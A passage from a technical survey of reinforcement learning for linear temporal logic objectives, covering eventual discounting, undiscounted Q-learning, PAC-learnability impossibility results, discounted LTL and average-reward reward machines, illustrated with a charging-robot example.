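Eventual discounting has the same objective as the construction in which Hahn and colleagues add a target t and send the agent there with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting move. A run with N accepting moves reaches t with probability 1 − ζᴺ, and each accepting visit is followed by one accepting move. For ζ = γ, the average over all runs is therefore the score:

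(1 − γ) · V_π = Pr_π(reach t), for every policy π.

Hahn and colleagues published this identity in January 2020, under the name "ζ-biased" discounted reward. One sentence of their theorem says to divide by 1 − ζ instead of multiplying, but the displayed formula is correct. The 2023 paper adds the explicit bound in terms of γ.

The older results about ζ therefore carry over to γ. If some policy is certain to satisfy the formula, any γ works, even 0.5. Policy C could never outscore such a policy, although the theorem's bound would still be 2.01 at γ = 0.99. If no policy is certain to satisfy the formula, γ has to exceed a threshold, above which the highest-scoring policies maximize the satisfaction probability exactly, not just to within some ε.

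With the random ending and a reward only at t, a run that makes 100 visits and then fails earns 1 with probability 0.63 and 0 otherwise. With discounting, the same run always earns 0.63 after normalization, so the average is the same but the signal is less noisy. The random ending, however, stops successful runs, which would otherwise go on forever.

Eventual discounting is also a limiting case of the scheme with two discount factors, γ_B at accepting states and γ elsewhere. When γ is exactly 1, the expected return equals the eventual-discounting score for γ_B. If γ_B stays fixed and γ approaches 1, the value of every policy approaches that score, and if γ_B then approaches 1, the score approaches the satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues let both factors approach 1 together but require (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) to tend to 0, so γ must approach 1 much faster than γ_B. Voloshin and colleagues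 can drop this condition because the ratio is already 0 when γ = 1. For example, a loop that takes 1,000 steps between accepting visits scores 0.50 with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, but scores 1 with γ = 1.

### Values that sustain themselves

Removing the discount brings back the false solutions that Bozkurt and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the store room, V = 0.99 · V has only the solution 0, but without a discount the equation becomes V = V, which every number solves. Xuan and Wang note that repeated updates normally converge because the solution is unique and every update is discounted. With undiscounted steps, some updates have no discount, and the solution may no longer be unique.

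For a fixed policy, Xuan and colleagues make the solution unique by setting the value to 0 in every closed component without an accepting state. From any other non-accepting state, the run almost surely reaches either an accepting state or one of these components, so the state's value is a weighted average of 0 and the values at accepting states. Substituting these averages leaves equations that involve only the values at accepting states. Each equation has a discount factor below 1, so the system has exactly one solution.

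In the robot's product, the designer can do part of this in advance by giving every pair containing *trap* the value 0, because the automaton is known. But the store room is a dead end because of the environment, so a learner without the transition table cannot be sure that waiting there will never get the robot out.

When the learner also chooses the actions, zeros at dead ends are not enough. Take again the robot that can wait in the loading bay. The ramp is worth 0.9, so the bay's value must satisfy

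V = max(V, 0.9),

and every V of at least 0.9 is a solution. The bay is not a dead end, so nobody would set its value to 0, and any estimate above 0.9 keeps the robot waiting.

### Q-learning without a discount

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that ordinary Q-learning works without a discount if loops of this kind are absent. "MEC" stands for maximal end component. The agent tries to reach a target, and every run ends either in a target state with value 1 or in a failure state with value 0. They assume that the remaining states contain no end component, so the agent cannot put off the ending forever.

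Under this assumption, the expected time to the end takes over the role of the discount factor. Let T(s) be the longest expected time to the end from state s under any policy. It is finite, because from every state there is some fixed minimum probability of ending within as many steps as there are non-terminal states. Taking one action uses up one step, so the average of T over the next states is at most T(s) − 1. Now suppose the error in the estimated values is at most c · T(s) at every state. After one round of exact updates, the error at s is at most

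c · (T(s) − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/T_max) · c · T(s),

where T_max is the largest T(s). Each round therefore shrinks the weighted error by at least the factor 1 − 1/T_max. An end component would make T_max infinite and the factor 1, and the argument would collapse.

A learner sees only sampled transitions, so each update also contains random noise with mean zero. If the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as one over the number of tries, the noise averages out. The estimates then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and from some point on the policy that follows the highest estimates is exactly optimal. The learner doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities or know T_max, but it cannot tell when its policy has become optimal.

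The argument also applies to eventual discounting, because of the identity with the random ending. An accepting move can end the run, so once t is added, no end component contains an accepting move. In the robot's building, the remaining loops are waiting in the hall, waiting in the store room, and moving around after the automaton has entered *trap*. If the designer fixes the values of the last two at 0 and removes the option of waiting in the hall, the theorem applies. The longest expected time to the end is then 2/(1 − ζ) steps, starting from the hall. At ζ = 0.99 this is 200 steps, and exact updates need about 460 rounds to shrink the error tenfold. At ζ = 0.9999 they need about 46,000. Moving ζ closer to 1 makes the objective more accurate and slows learning in the same proportion.

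Chang and Bansal note that merging each maximal end component into a single state puts any MDP into the required form. However, this requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner that starts with no knowledge of the environment lacks that information. Chang and Bansal name handling arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step.

They also stress that their guarantee depends on no numerical parameter, unlike reward schemes whose threshold depends on the transition probabilities. This is true for reachability, but to learn a recurrence property this way, the agent must either know which end components are accepting, which again requires knowing which transitions are possible, or use the random ending, which again requires determining how close ζ must be to 1.

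Their tests used nine standard verification benchmarks, with a limit of 36 hours. One version of the algorithm updates its estimates as it moves. The other stores each episode and applies the updates from the last step to the first. The backward version came within 0.0005 of the optimal value on all nine, but the benchmarks were not equally informative:

- On six of them the optimum is 1. Chang and Bansal explain the fast results there with a case in which every possible ending is a success, so the agent has nothing to choose between.
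- The other three contained end components, which they merged before training.
- On one of those three, the optimum is 0.00002 and the final error was also 0.00002. An estimate that had never moved from its initial value of 0 would have had the same error.

On a benchmark whose goal lies 76 steps from the start, the forward version's estimate was still 0 after 280 million samples, although every episode had reached the goal. The backward version's estimate was exact within 215 samples. Separate proofs guarantee that both versions converge, but not how quickly.

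### Indifference to delay

Eventual discounting gives the same score to a robot that recharges every second step and one that recharges every millionth step. Chang and Bansal describe the same property for reachability, where an action that reaches the target at once and one that gets there through a chain of k further states both have value 1. Equal scores are correct for judging whether the agent satisfies the formula, but may not be for a robot that somebody wants to use.

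Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, give up the guarantee for this reason. They train one neural network to follow many formulas, including ones it has not seen in training. They first extend the theorem to this setting, where the loss and the visit count become averages over formulas. An average loss of 0.05 would still allow the agent to fail completely on one formula in twenty. They then discount every step instead, because eventual discounting gives all policies that eventually reach `a` the same return for the formula `F a`, however long they take. They prefer faster policies "even if their overall satisfaction probability might be slightly reduced".

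The size of the reduction depends on the environment. Suppose one option always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every ten steps, while a riskier option leads either to a loop that visits one every two steps or to a dead end. The table gives the highest probability of the dead end that an agent will accept for a chance at the faster loop.

| Discount at accepting states | Discount elsewhere | Highest risk accepted |
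|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 1 | none |

Discounting every step can therefore reduce the probability of satisfaction substantially, although Jackermeier and Abate expect their policies to satisfy the formulas with high probability in general. The scheme with two discount factors still prefers faster loops, but here it gives up less than one percentage point of satisfaction probability for them. Jackermeier and Abate do not test this scheme, and they leave experiments with an eventually discounted version of their own method to future work. That version would give the network information about which steps of a task lead to an accepting state. They also point to discounted LTL, a variant of the logic in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 that falls as satisfaction takes longer. In discounted LTL, the designer specifies in the formula how much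 speed matters.

Finite training episodes can also unintentionally make delay matter again. For policy-gradient learning, which directly adjusts a policy to increase its return, Voloshin and colleagues add up the rewards from each step to the end of the episode. Suppose one robot always keeps its rule and recharges every tenth step. Another keeps the rule on 60% of runs, recharging every second step, and never recharges on the rest. Over an infinite run with γ = 0.99, they score 1 and 0.6. In a 100-step episode, the first robot recharges 10 times and scores 0.10, while the second recharges up to 50 times and scores 0.24 on average. The first robot scores higher only when episodes last about 900 steps or more. Learners that also estimate the value of the state where an episode ends can avoid this error if those estimates are right.

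## Why no finite amount of data gives a guarantee in general

A learner cannot safely set ζ or γ from experience, because a small risk may never appear in its data. Yang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no other method gives a general guarantee either, because the difficulty comes from the formulas and remains whatever reward is chosen.

### The theorem

This section considers probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N can depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, so the same N must work in every environment of a given size.

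Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has a learner with this guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies it. For example, "p holds now and at the next step" is finitary, but G¬b, Fg and GFc are not. "Visit the charger within every 50 steps" is not finitary either, because the deadline applies forever. None of the 55 common patterns in Spot's documentation is finitary, so the theorem rules out a PAC guarantee for all of them.

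The result holds even when the learner has strong advantages. It may use a generative model, which returns a sampled next state for any state and action it queries, so it can sample from a state without first having to reach it. Its policy may use unlimited memory, and there is no limit on the time it takes to compute that policy from the samples.

### Two environments that look alike

The proof that Fh ("eventually reach h") has no such learner uses two environments with the same three states. The agent starts in g and can never leave the goal h or the trap q once it enters either one.

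| Action in g | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| a₂ | q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

Always choosing a₁ succeeds with probability 1 in the first environment and fails with probability 1 in the second, so the learner has to find out which one it is in.

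1. Both actions leave g with probability p, so every policy leaves g eventually. If it leaves by a₁, it reaches h in the first environment and q in the second, and the reverse holds for a₂. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1.
2. The best satisfaction probability is 1 in both environments. For ε < ½, no policy can be within ε of the best in both.
3. As long as no sample has left g, the data have the same distribution in both environments. Whatever the learner does with such data, its probability of returning a good policy is at most ½ in at least one of them.
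4. N samples all fail to leave g with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the environments, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, and this must not exceed δ.

Solving for N gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With N = 10,000 and p = 10⁻⁶, the chance of seeing any transition out of g is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or about 1%. The learner therefore succeeds with probability at most 50.5% in one of the two environments. A success probability of 90% in both environments requires at least 1.6 million samples, or 1.6 billion if p is 10⁻⁹. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is enough for every environment.

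The same pair also rules out a guarantee for the safety rule G¬q, "never reach the trap". Every run ends in either h or q, so the probability of avoiding q equals the probability of reaching h. A violation of G¬q happens at a definite step, so a monitor would record it at once. But the learner can use that record only if its data contain a violation, and in this example 10,000 samples contain none about 99% of the time. A safety constraint gives the learner a cost to minimize, but it doesn't limit how long the learner may have to wait before first incurring that cost.

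The same difficulty arises in constrained problems. Suppose the learner must return a policy that satisfies Fh with probability at least 0.9. Each environment has a policy that meets this threshold, but no single policy meets it in both, whatever the reward is.

### From two formulas to all the others

The same lower bound on N applies to GFc if we relabel the states so that c holds in h but not in g or q. While the agent is in g, the formula can still turn out true or false, and it turns out true exactly when the agent reaches h.

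For other formulas, Yang and colleagues replace single states with chains and loops that produce longer sequences of labels. They need a sequence that ends by repeating a fixed block forever and is "uncommittable", meaning that it satisfies the formula, but switching to one fixed continuation after any number of repetitions would violate it. A sequence that violates the formula also qualifies if switching to such a continuation would satisfy it. The loop replaces g. One action leaves the loop and continues the repetition forever, and the other leaves it and starts the continuation.

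The proof that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable sequence uses the cycles in a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. Suppose no path leads from a reachable accepting cycle to a rejecting one. Then a run that reaches an accepting cycle can no longer fail, so every satisfying sequence has a good prefix and the formula is co-safety. A formula that is not co-safety therefore has a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting one, and repeating the accepting cycle gives an uncommittable sequence. By the same reasoning, a formula that is not safety has a rejecting cycle with a path to an accepting one. A formula that is both safety and co-safety is finitary, so every non-finitary formula has at least one of these cycles.

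A PAC guarantee is possible for a finitary formula, because the formula becomes an ordinary task with episodes of H steps and a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and PAC algorithms exist for such tasks. The number of samples they need grows with H and with the size of the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### Fifteen learners put to the test

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing learners need more samples as p falls. They combined five reward schemes, including Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors and three versions of the ζ construction, with Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA, which gave 15 learners. They trained these on Fh in the three-state environment, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. In a second task, the learners had to reach a goal on a grid with trap cells,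 where each move failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. For each of the 105 settings per task, they repeated the training until they could precisely estimate how often the learner returned a policy within 0.1 of the best.

For every p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. Smaller values of p moved the curve to the right, and the other learners and the grid gave similar results. Yang and colleagues describe the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially. But they reduced p by the same factor each time, so growth proportional to 1/p would look exponential from one setting to the next. The lower bound rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to about 1,600 at p = 0.001.

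The learners do work once they have enough data. (The experimenters had picked settings under which all 15 converged within 100,000 steps.) But a user who doesn't know p cannot tell which curve applies, so cannot tell when to stop.

### Translating the formula into discounted reward

Discounted reward has PAC algorithms, so a faithful translation from formulas to discounted reward would get around the theorem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently showed that such translations face the same obstacle.

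The simplest translation replaces the formula with a reward and leaves the environment unchanged. The designer must choose this reward without knowing the transition probabilities. Suppose that action a₁ takes the agent straight to the goal, while a₂ takes it to a waiting room it can never leave. Any correct reward must give a₁ a higher return than a₂, by some margin. Now change the probabilities slightly, so that a₁ leads to a trap the agent can't leave with probability δ, and the agent moves from the waiting room to the goal with probability δ at each step. Action a₂ now reaches the goal eventually with probability 1, while a₁ reaches it only with probability 1 − δ, so a₂ is optimal. But if δ is small enough, a₁ still has the higher discounted return, because the returns barely change when the agent is almost certain to stay in the waiting room until later rewards are negligible. This holds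 for every discount factor below 1, even if the reward depends on the entire history.

Most of the methods in use also modify the environment. Alur and colleagues define a step-wise sampling-based reduction as a new environment that a program can simulate using the old environment's simulator as a black box. Each step in the new environment takes at most one step in the old one, and the new environment's rules cannot depend on the old transition probabilities. The product with an automaton is a reduction of this kind. So is the random ending, since the program needs only a biased coin toss to end the run with probability 1 − ζ after each accepting move.

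They then use two notions of robustness:

- An objective is robust if, after a small enough change to the transition probabilities, the policies that are optimal in the changed environment are still near-optimal in the original one. Discounted reward is robust. Reachability is not, as the waiting room shows: a₂ is optimal for every δ > 0, but its probability of reaching the goal drops to 0 when δ = 0. Safety fails in a similar way.
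- A reduction is robust if every sufficiently near-optimal policy in the new environment translates back into a near-optimal policy in the old one. A learner needs this, because a PAC algorithm finds only near-optimal policies.

They show that no robust step-wise reduction exists from safety or reachability to discounted reward. The reduction cannot depend on δ, so it maps two nearly identical environments to two new ones that are also nearly identical. Because discounted reward is robust, a policy that is optimal in one of the new environments is near-optimal in the other. Translated back to the original environments, that policy would have to be optimal for a small δ > 0 and near-optimal for δ = 0, and no such policy exists.

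Alur and colleagues list as an open problem whether a reduction could preserve exactly optimal policies if it didn't have to preserve near-optimal ones. The waiting room example also seems to rule this out for a fixed discount factor and a finite new environment. The new environment has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so one of them must be optimal for arbitrarily small positive δ. Discounted returns vary continuously with the transition probabilities, so that policy is also optimal at δ = 0. Translated back, it would have to choose both a₂ and a₁, which is impossible.

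This rules out any discount factor fixed in advance for all environments. It does not contradict the results about ζ or the two discount factors, which show that a good enough value exists for each environment. It also does not rule out a learner that keeps raising the discount factor as it learns. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a robust reduction exists if simulating one step of the new environment may take an unlimited number of steps in the original, though they add that such a simulation might be very slow.

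Long-run average reward can express reachability exactly, by giving a reward of 1 at every step after the agent has reached the goal. For GFb, however, provably no single finite reward machine (an automaton that issues rewards) that reads only the labels works in every environment, because it cannot avoid giving less reward for rare visits to b than for frequent ones.

Alur and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem, but it is narrower than Yang and colleagues'. It shows that no PAC algorithm handles all safety properties by giving one that no PAC algorithm can handle, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem determines, for each LTL formula, whether a PAC algorithm can handle it.

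### Knowing more, or waiting longer

The first way around this problem is to assume something about the environment. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, then 4,603 tries of a₁ in state g have a 99% chance of revealing a transition that distinguishes the two environments. With such a lower bound, a learner that estimates the transition probabilities can give a PAC guarantee. An algorithm can also give a weaker guarantee, by reporting how close to optimal its policy is instead of meeting an ε chosen in advance. Yang and colleagues cite such a method by Ashok and colleagues (2019), which runs for a given time and returns a policy with its own ε. That ε may be 1, in which case nothing is guaranteed, and the method still requires a known lower bound on the transition probabilities.

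The alternative is to accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, turn the missing knowledge into a series of guesses. Their algorithm works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Each stage goes as follows:

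1. Simulate a number of runs, mostly with the actions that looked best in the previous stage and sometimes with random ones.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities from below, allowing for sampling error.
3. Merge each apparent end component into a single state. The guess matters here. If an action really had a way out of the component, its probability would be at least 1/2ᵏ, so enough tries without an exit make a hidden one unlikely.
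4. Compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target. The upper bound treats all the probability that the estimates leave unassigned as success.
5. Return the policy with the highest upper bounds.

At some stage the guess falls below the true minimum probability, and each stage's guarantee holds from then on. Later, 1/2ᵏ also falls below the gap between the best deterministic stationary policy and the next best, so a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best must be optimal. The failure probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After some finite stage, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies.

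This is stronger than ordinary convergence in the limit, which requires only that the policies' values approach the optimum. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, the only earlier method with an asymptotic guarantee for LTL, by Le and colleagues (2024), achieves the weaker form. Chang and Bansal consider an asymptotic guarantee "close to the best one can hope for" here.

The user is not given a time to stop. In the three-state environment with p = 10⁻⁶, the promises begin at stage 20, the first at which 1/2ᵏ is below p, but the user cannot tell from the data that this stage has come. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap between policies from the numbers of states and actions and the denominators of the transition probabilities. For this environment, the bound is about 4 · 10⁻⁷⁸, while the true gap is 1. Using the bound would put the decisive stage at 258.

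They tested the algorithm on nine standard verification benchmarks, with ten trials each. In the median benchmark, the returned policies stopped improving at stage 2. The guarantee at that stage assumes that no transition has a probability below ¼, so this early success is probably due more to the benchmarks than to the theory. In Zeroconf, for example, the reported optimum is 0, so any policy is optimal. In a model of the dining philosophers problem, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so a user could not have confirmed the result from the bounds until much later.

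### Changing what the formula means

A designer can also keep the PAC guarantee by changing the objective. The most direct change is to evaluate only a fixed number of steps, using a temporal logic for finite sequences. This loses the distinctions that liveness depends on, because GFp and FGp then both mean only that p holds at the last step.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a more general condition for PAC-learnability. An objective assigns a number to every infinite run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. A learner can then ignore everything after step H and solve a task of fixed length, so every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. Discounted reward meets this condition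 whenever γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. If a program can compute the objective to any accuracy, the learner also needs only bounded computation. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An LTL formula takes only the values 0 and 1, so it meets the continuity condition exactly when it is finitary.

Yang and colleagues apply the condition to three objectives, including Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors. That scheme is PAC-learnable at fixed γ_B and γ, but the guarantee concerns the discounted score. With γ = 0.99999 and p = 10⁻⁶, the best policy in the three-state environment scores only 0.09, because the agent usually takes so long to reach h. A learner with ε = 0.1 may therefore return the policy that always ends in the trap without violating the guarantee. Eventual discounting is not continuous, because it ignores delay. Two runs can agree for a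 billion steps and still have normalized scores of 1 and 0. In the three-state pair, its scores are the satisfaction probabilities, so the impossibility proof applies directly.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) shows that a PAC algorithm exists for all formulas in a version of discounted LTL where every temporal operator has a factor λ below 1. Each formula has a value between 0 and 1. If p first holds at step n, F_λ p is worth λⁿ. If p first fails at step n, G_λ p is worth 1 − λⁿ. Negation subtracts the value from 1, and "and" takes the smaller of two values.

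For the charger, the discounted formula is G_λ F_λ c. Its value is 1 minus the largest penalty for any stretch without a charge, where a stretch of m steps that begins at step n has the penalty λⁿ(1 − λᵐ). The penalty is larger for longer stretches and smaller for later ones. The table gives the values at λ = 0.99 for three robots that start on the charger.

| Robot | GFc | Value of G_λ F_λ c |
|---|---|---|
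| Recharges every 2nd step forever | true | 0.990 |
| Recharges every 2nd step until step 500, then never again | false | 0.990 |
| Recharges every 100th step forever | true | 0.376 |

The first two robots have exactly the same value, even though the second abandons the charger after step 500. Its penalty for that endless stretch is 0.0065, less than the 0.0099 for the single step it spends away from the charger at the start. The third robot follows the original rule forever but has a much lower value than the second robot, which breaks it. A constraint requiring an expected value of at least 0.95 would admit the second robot and reject the third.

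Raising λ to 0.9999 ranks these three correctly, with the third robot at 0.990 and the second at 0.05. But the learner then has to look much further ahead, and a robot that abandons the charger after about 92,100 steps ties with one that never does. For any λ below 1, some robot can abandon the charger without penalty.

Discounting also gives value to formulas that no run can satisfy. G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p requires p to hold forever and also to fail at some point. An agent that can make p false at any step does best to do so when λⁿ is closest to ½, which is step 69 for λ = 0.99, and it scores about ½. It must therefore count to 69, and the count gets longer as λ approaches 1. If all operators have the same λ, an optimal finite-memory policy always exists, and a reward machine with ordinary discounting expresses the formula exactly. Different factors would let a designer penalize long gaps and early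 abandonment separately, but an optimal policy may then need infinite memory. Alur and colleagues list computing an optimal policy in that case as an open problem, even when the transition table is known.

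## Average-reward formulations

Each discounted method has a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. Long-run average reward has no discount factor. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the average reward of a policy is the limit, as T grows, of

E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}) / T].

(For policies whose average keeps oscillating, the usual definition takes the lower limit.)

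No finite stretch of rewards affects the average reward. A robot that spends its first million steps in the hall and then shuttles to and from the charger forever has the same average reward as one that shuttles from the start. Whether a run satisfies GFc doesn't depend on any finite beginning either, so average reward seems well suited to liveness.

### Why counting visits still fails

If the designer again gives a reward of 1 at every accepting visit, the average reward is the long-run fraction of steps spent in accepting states. A robot that recharges every second step scores 0.5, and one that recharges every thousandth step scores 0.001. One that recharges at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies GFc but scores 0, the same as a robot that never recharges. An agent will still risk failure for more frequent visits, as in Voloshin and colleagues' choice between a guaranteed slow loop and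 a risky fast one.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that no other reward on single transitions works in general. One of its examples is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, the car drives elsewhere forever and collects the same rewards as a car that never went, so both have the same average reward. A reward that also depends on the automaton's state can differ between the two cars.

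The other example is harder to repair. In the hall of a different building, the robot can ride or queue. Riding takes it with probability p₁ to a charger where it can stay forever, and otherwise to a dead end. Queueing leaves it in the hall with probability p₂, and otherwise takes it past a charger and back to the hall. If both probabilities are 1, only riding satisfies GFc, so staying at the charger must have a higher reward than queueing in the hall. If both are very slightly below 1, queueing forever satisfies GFc with probability 1, while riding does so only with probability p₁. But the average rewards barely change, so riding still has the higher one.

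Adding the automaton's state does not help here, because a robot that queues is in the same automaton state almost all the time in both cases. The reward for queueing has to depend on whether queueing has ever led to the charger.

### Rewarding a routine

Alur and colleagues' negative result about average reward covers only reward machines that read labels. Le and colleagues use a reward machine that reads the environment's states and actions, so the result does not apply to it.

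In the first case, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The machine then rewards every step that the agent spends in a fixed routine, whether or not that step is an accepting visit. A routine is an accepting end component with exactly one allowed action in each state, and every accepting end component contains one. The designer can find it by repeatedly picking a state with several allowed actions, keeping one that starts a path to an accepting state, and deleting the others along with any states that become unreachable.

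In the robot's building, "drive from the hall, leave the charger" is a routine. The machine follows the automaton and gives a reward of 1 at every step that starts in (hall, *away*) or (charger, *home*). If the robot takes any other action in those states, such as waiting or taking the shortcut, the machine enters a sink and gives no more rewards.

Every run then has an average reward of 1 or 0. A run with an average of 1 satisfies the rule with probability 1, so a policy's average reward is never above its satisfaction probability. Conversely, a run that satisfies the rule reaches a state in some routine with probability 1. If the agent follows the routine from then on, its average reward is at least as high as the original policy's satisfaction probability. The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum satisfaction probability, and both are 0.9 in the robot's building.

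Any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best is therefore also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues showed that no step-wise reduction to discounted reward has this property.

Rewarding every step in the whole accepting component would not work, because a robot that waited in the hall forever would also score 1. But insisting on a routine means that a robot that shuttles forever and takes a short break each day scores 0, although it keeps the rule. This does no harm if satisfaction is the only aim. If the designer also wants the robot to earn some other reward, a lower limit of q on the machine's average does guarantee a satisfaction probability of at least q, but the robot can do no other work on the runs that count. (Wagner and colleagues, who trade one recurrence condition against another, do reduce their problem to a constrained average-reward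 problem.)

### When the possible transitions are unknown

Without a list of possible transitions, the machine has to build one. Its state has three parts:

- q, the current state of a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula.
- E, the set of transitions in the product MDP that have occurred so far.
- f, a flag that turns off when the agent departs from the current routine and turns on again when a new transition occurs.

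The machine computes its routines as if E contained every possible transition, and revises them whenever E grows. To build it, the designer needs to know the states, actions, labels and automaton, but not the transition probabilities, or even which of them are zero.

Some routines will be wrong at first. Suppose the robot always takes the shortcut and then leaves the charger. After one successful round trip, these two actions look like a routine, and the robot earns 1 per step. On average, it slips into the zone after about 20 trips. This transition shows that the shortcut can leave the supposed component, so the rewards stop. An agent that repeats an action forever will, with probability 1, see every outcome that the action can have, so a routine that keeps earning rewards forever is almost surely real. If the shortcut's risk were one in a million, though, the misplaced rewards would continue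 for about a million trips.

The record E makes the machine exponentially large. The robot's product MDP has 18 possible transitions, so there are up to 2¹⁸ (262,144) sets to distinguish. When the possible transitions are known, the machine is about the same size as the automaton.

### Optimal policies only in the limit

Standard average-reward learners assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, which fails here because E never shrinks. Le and colleagues instead solve a series of discounted problems. In stage k, they run a PAC algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

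Suppose a deterministic stationary policy has an average reward g below the best. At stage k, its discounted return falls short by roughly g · k, which eventually exceeds the tolerance of 1/k. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so from some stage on, the algorithm returns only those with the best average reward, which also have the highest satisfaction probability. This is the strong kind of convergence, although Palasamudram and colleagues claim only the weaker kind.

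The argument requires deterministic policies, although the lemma it uses covers all memoryless policies. A randomized policy could, at stage k, take a fatal risk with probability 1/k³ at each step. It would lose less than 1/k in discounted return, so it would be within the tolerance at every stage, but its average reward would always be 0.

As with Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm, the user cannot tell when the decisive stage has come.

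### Learning without restarts

Kazemi and colleagues restrict the environment and the specification so that a standard average-reward learner works. The agent learns from one endless run without being reset.

The environment must be communicating, which means that from every state some policy can reach every other state. The robot's hall, charger and zone would form a communicating MDP on their own, because the robot can drive back out of the zone. The whole building does not, because the robot cannot return to the loading bay or leave the store room.

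The rule must be an absolute liveness property, meaning that a satisfying run still satisfies it after any finite prefix is added to the start. In LTL, these are the satisfiable formulas φ that are equivalent to Fφ. GFc and FGy qualify, but G¬b does not, because a prefix containing b violates it.

Putting F in front of any satisfiable formula turns it into an absolute liveness property, but can change its meaning. F(G¬b ∧ GFc) allows the robot to enter the zone any finite number of times, so the method cannot enforce the safety part of the robot's rule. An agent that learns in a single run could hardly enforce it anyway without prior knowledge, since its early mistakes are part of that run.

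In a communicating MDP, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness property is either 0 or 1, because the agent can always reach a place where it can succeed, if one exists. Rewarding each accepting transition is therefore safe again. The average reward favors frequent accepting transitions, but the agent cannot make them more frequent by risking permanent failure, because the environment has no dead ends. If accepting transitions can occur at a positive rate, a deterministic stationary policy with the highest average reward makes them at a positive rate wherever it settles, and so satisfies the property with probability 1.

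The automaton can still create dead ends of its own. For "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", it must commit to one half of the formula and cannot switch if only the other half turns out to be true. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action, which returns the automaton to its starting state without changing the environment's state. The agent receives 1 for an accepting move, a negative reward c for a reset, and 0 otherwise.

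Any finite number of resets is harmless because it only adds a prefix to the part of the run that the automaton finally accepts. But a policy that resets forever does not satisfy the specification, so c has to be low enough that such a policy averages less reward than the best satisfying policy. Suppose one policy repeatedly makes 99 accepting moves and then has to reset, while the best satisfying policy makes an accepting move every tenth step. With c = −1, the first averages 0.98 and the second 0.1. The agent prefers the second only if c is below −89.

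The proof gives a sufficient threshold of −1/p_min, where p_min is a lower bound on how often deterministic stationary policies reset if they never stop resetting. This bound depends on the transition probabilities, so there is still an unknown parameter, in a different form. The result also covers only deterministic stationary policies. For FGa, an agent following a non-stationary policy could see one a before resetting, then two, then three, and so on. Its average reward would approach 1, the same as for seeing a forever, but it would violate the formula.

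The learner is Differential Q-learning, which keeps a value Q(s, a) for each state and action and an estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it computes

d = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

It then adds αd to Q(s, a) and ηαd to r̄, where α is the step size and η a positive constant. Subtracting r̄ from every reward keeps the values finite without a discount.

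The resets make the product MDP communicating. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable c, the learner then converges to a policy with the highest satisfaction probability. The convergence result they rely on requires suitably decreasing step sizes, an essentially unique solution to the value equation, and exploration that keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely at comparable rates. It does not bound how long convergence takes.

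They also allow environments with extra states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, such as a loading bay whose only exit is the ramp. In that case, the rule must also remain true when a finite prefix is removed, as GFc does.

### Earning a second average reward

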